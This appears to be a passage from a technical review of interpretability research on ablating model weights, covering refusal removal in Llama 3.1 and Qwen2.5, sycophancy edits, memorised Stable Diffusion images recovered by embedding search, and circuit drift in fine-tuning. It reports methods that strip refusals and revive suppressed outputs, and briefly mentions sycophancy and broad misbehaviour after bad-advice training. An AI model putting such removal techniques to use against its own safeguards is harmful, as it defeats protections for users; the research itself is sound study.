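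The edit had no consistent effect on two related behaviours, giving overly positive feedback and validating a user's personal views. The selected weights were thus too broad to count as "the sycophancy weights", because they also support some useful updating, and too narrow, because they don't support everything that people call sycophancy.

### Different sets with the same effect

Removing different sets of weights can reduce the same behaviour, so a successful removal does not show that those weights alone were responsible. In the B-TAP experiment, removing the top-ranked weights reduced harmful replies, but so did removing the next-ranked group instead, which had no weights in common with the first. Bayazit and colleagues also learned different masks that suppressed the same facts by removing mostly different weights.

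Orgad and colleagues used two procedures to remove refusals from Llama 3.1 8B. The two had similar effects on the model's behaviour, but the reported overlap between their sets of weights was only 0.02%. Taken at face value, this would mean that two almost entirely different sets were each necessary for the same behaviour.

The figure is harder to interpret than it looks, because one set was about 2,600 times larger than the other. Suppose the overlap is the number of shared weights divided by the number of weights in either set, which is the measure used elsewhere in the same study. Even if the larger set contained every weight in the smaller one, the overlap would be only

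$$\frac{1}{2600}\approx 0.038\%.$$

On this measure, an overlap of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller set was also in the larger one. If the figure is instead a share of the smaller set, only one in 5,000 of its weights was also in the larger set. Orgad and colleagues don't say which they mean, so the number is weak evidence that the sets were truly different.

The side effects are a better clue. After the larger removal, Qwen2.5-14B gave fluent but wrong explanations of why requests were harmful. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software by saying that "pirate software" was ambiguous. After the smaller removal, models tended to answer the harmful request instead of explaining why it was harmful. Two removals can evidently end the same behaviour but have different side effects.

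Repeating a ranking won't reveal this variety. The high overlap between Shapira and colleagues' samples shows that their formula gives stable results, but the formula will tend to pick the same weights even if many other sets would work. A learned mask may look less reliable than a ranking because its runs find different sets that work.

The weights within a set can also depend on each other. Orgad and colleagues removed the selected weights from only the first or only the second half of each model's layers, using the strongest attack with refusals disabled. Lower scores mean fewer or less useful harmful replies.

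| Selected weights removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| First half of the layers only | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Second half of the layers only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

In Llama, the first half of the layers accounts for most of the effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing either half alone seems to have very little effect, judging by the unedited model's score of 0.64 in a similar test on other requests. Removing both halves lowers the score to 0.13. Someone testing only one half at a time would probably have concluded that neither mattered.

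This resembles the earlier example of two redundant weights, but part of the jump may come from how the classifier scores replies. If a reply remains usable until the damage reaches a certain level, two moderate losses could each have little effect alone but a large effect together. In either case, the test shows that the whole set was necessary without showing that each part was.

### Memorised images that come back

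Removing weights may also block only one of several routes to a behaviour. *Finding DoRI* tests for this in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can reproduce some of its training pictures almost exactly when given their original captions.

The study examines two existing ways of removing such pictures. NeMo looks for neurons that are unusually active for a memorised caption, then checks their influence one at a time. Wanda scores each weight by its size and the activity that reaches it, and removes those that score highest for the caption. Both methods use thresholds and select weights using a single caption for each picture.

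An image generator turns a caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it uses to guide the picture. The researchers started with the original caption's embedding and used gradient descent to look for a nearby one that made the edited model produce the picture again. They did not change the model's weights. They counted a picture as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts came close enough to the original.

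| Model | Removal method | Reproduced from the caption | Reproduced after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Before any weights were removed, version 1.4 reproduced 98% of these pictures from their captions. After Wanda removed weights, the model reproduced none of them by the usual test. The search brought most of them back, so the weights Wanda left in place must still have been able to produce them.

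The embedding seems to have acted mainly as a new trigger for something the model still held. If the search had instead put the pictures into the embeddings, it would prove nothing about the weights. To test this, the researchers ran the same search, limited to 50 steps, on pictures that the model had not memorised, and it reproduced at most 2% of them. Reliably producing an arbitrary picture took more than 500 steps, whereas a single step was enough to recover 73% of the memorised pictures after NeMo.

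Such triggers were easy to find. For one memorised picture, the researchers started searches from 100 random embeddings, and every search found an embedding that reproduced the picture. These embeddings were widely scattered and produced different patterns of activity inside the model. Wanda selected different weights for each one. In most layers, two selections for the same picture shared less than 60% of the weights that appeared in either, about as much as selections for different pictures.

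These results clearly show that one caption is too little evidence for choosing which weights to remove. They give weaker support to the study's conclusion that memorisation isn't local, because different triggers can follow different paths and still pass through a few shared weights. The study also didn't test a mask learned from many triggers at once, which would have a better chance of finding such weights.

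Some other results favour the study's conclusion. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, got rid of the pictures but badly damaged the model. Repeatedly extending NeMo's selection to cover newly found triggers still failed. But retraining all the weights against many triggers cut the rate after a new search to 2% in version 1.4, with no loss of image quality.

Language models need a comparable test, because a model that stops reciting a memorised text after one opening may still recite it after another. Merullo and colleagues found a mild form of this when they moved memorised text to a different place in the prompt. The range of attacks in the B-TAP study serves a similar purpose, since each attack is a different way of eliciting a harmful reply.

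### Locations that move during training

Even if a method correctly locates the weights behind a behaviour, their location may change with further training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in two models, of 7 and 8 billion weights, while training the models further on particular tasks. They tracked whole weight matrices and the connections between them, so the study can't show what happens to single weights.

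They found the circuits with a version of Edge Pruning, and measured the effect $I_{ji}$ on the model's output of disturbing the connection from matrix $j$ to matrix $i$. The distance between the circuits before and after training is the total change in these effects, which they then rescaled to make tasks comparable:

$$\text{distance}=\sum_{j,i}\left|I_{ji}^{\text{after}}-I_{ji}^{\text{before}}\right|.$$

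The circuits changed substantially, even for a task on which a model already had more than 85% accuracy. Attention matrices changed more than the matrices in the layers of neurons. Circuits for tasks that depend on recalling facts relied more on the layers of neurons, and they also changed less than circuits for tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern.

Some of this movement could be noise, since repeated runs of Edge Pruning differ even on one unchanged model. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found from different samples of examples of the same task, and the rankings of attention connections often had a correlation of only 0.5–0.7. But on one task, increasing the number of training examples from 500 to 100,000 made the circuits more consistent and barely changed the distance, which suggests that much of the movement was real.

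The movement matters because researchers often locate the parts behind a behaviour and then train only those. Chen and colleagues compared training 800 located matrices with training 800 random ones. On an arithmetic task, both did better than training the whole model, but the located matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Locating a larger circuit did give an advantage, perhaps because it included more of the matrices that would matter later.

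They suggest that the method has looked better in earlier work because researchers often tested it on factual knowledge, whose location moves less. Their evidence for this is thin. When they trained a model to forget facts about biology, it got 73.6% of the test questions wrong with located matrices and 71.6% with random ones. When they trained it to stop continuing repeated patterns, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. Localisation had a larger advantage for the biology facts, at 2 points compared with 0.3, but the advantage was small in both cases.

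These results also come from a different kind of test than ablation. A set of matrices could currently be necessary for a behaviour and still be a poor choice to train, because training can build the behaviour elsewhere. The B-TAP models that recovered their harmful replies may have rebuilt the behaviour elsewhere, or they may have repaired the damaged parts.

One of Orgad and colleagues' experiments gives more reason to think that knowing where a behaviour is located can help predict the effects of training. Training a model on one kind of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues selected weights linked to the bad advice and zeroed them in the original model before training it on that advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice just as readily, but it misbehaved less often on unrelated questions. Zeroing random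 weights beforehand had no such effect.

The selection did rely on information available only after training, because Orgad and colleagues first trained another copy of the model on the bad advice and used its replies to score the original weights. Similarly, Chen and colleagues trained a model in full, located the circuit in it, and then trained only the circuit's matrices in a fresh copy. On the arithmetic task, this clearly beat using the circuit found before training.
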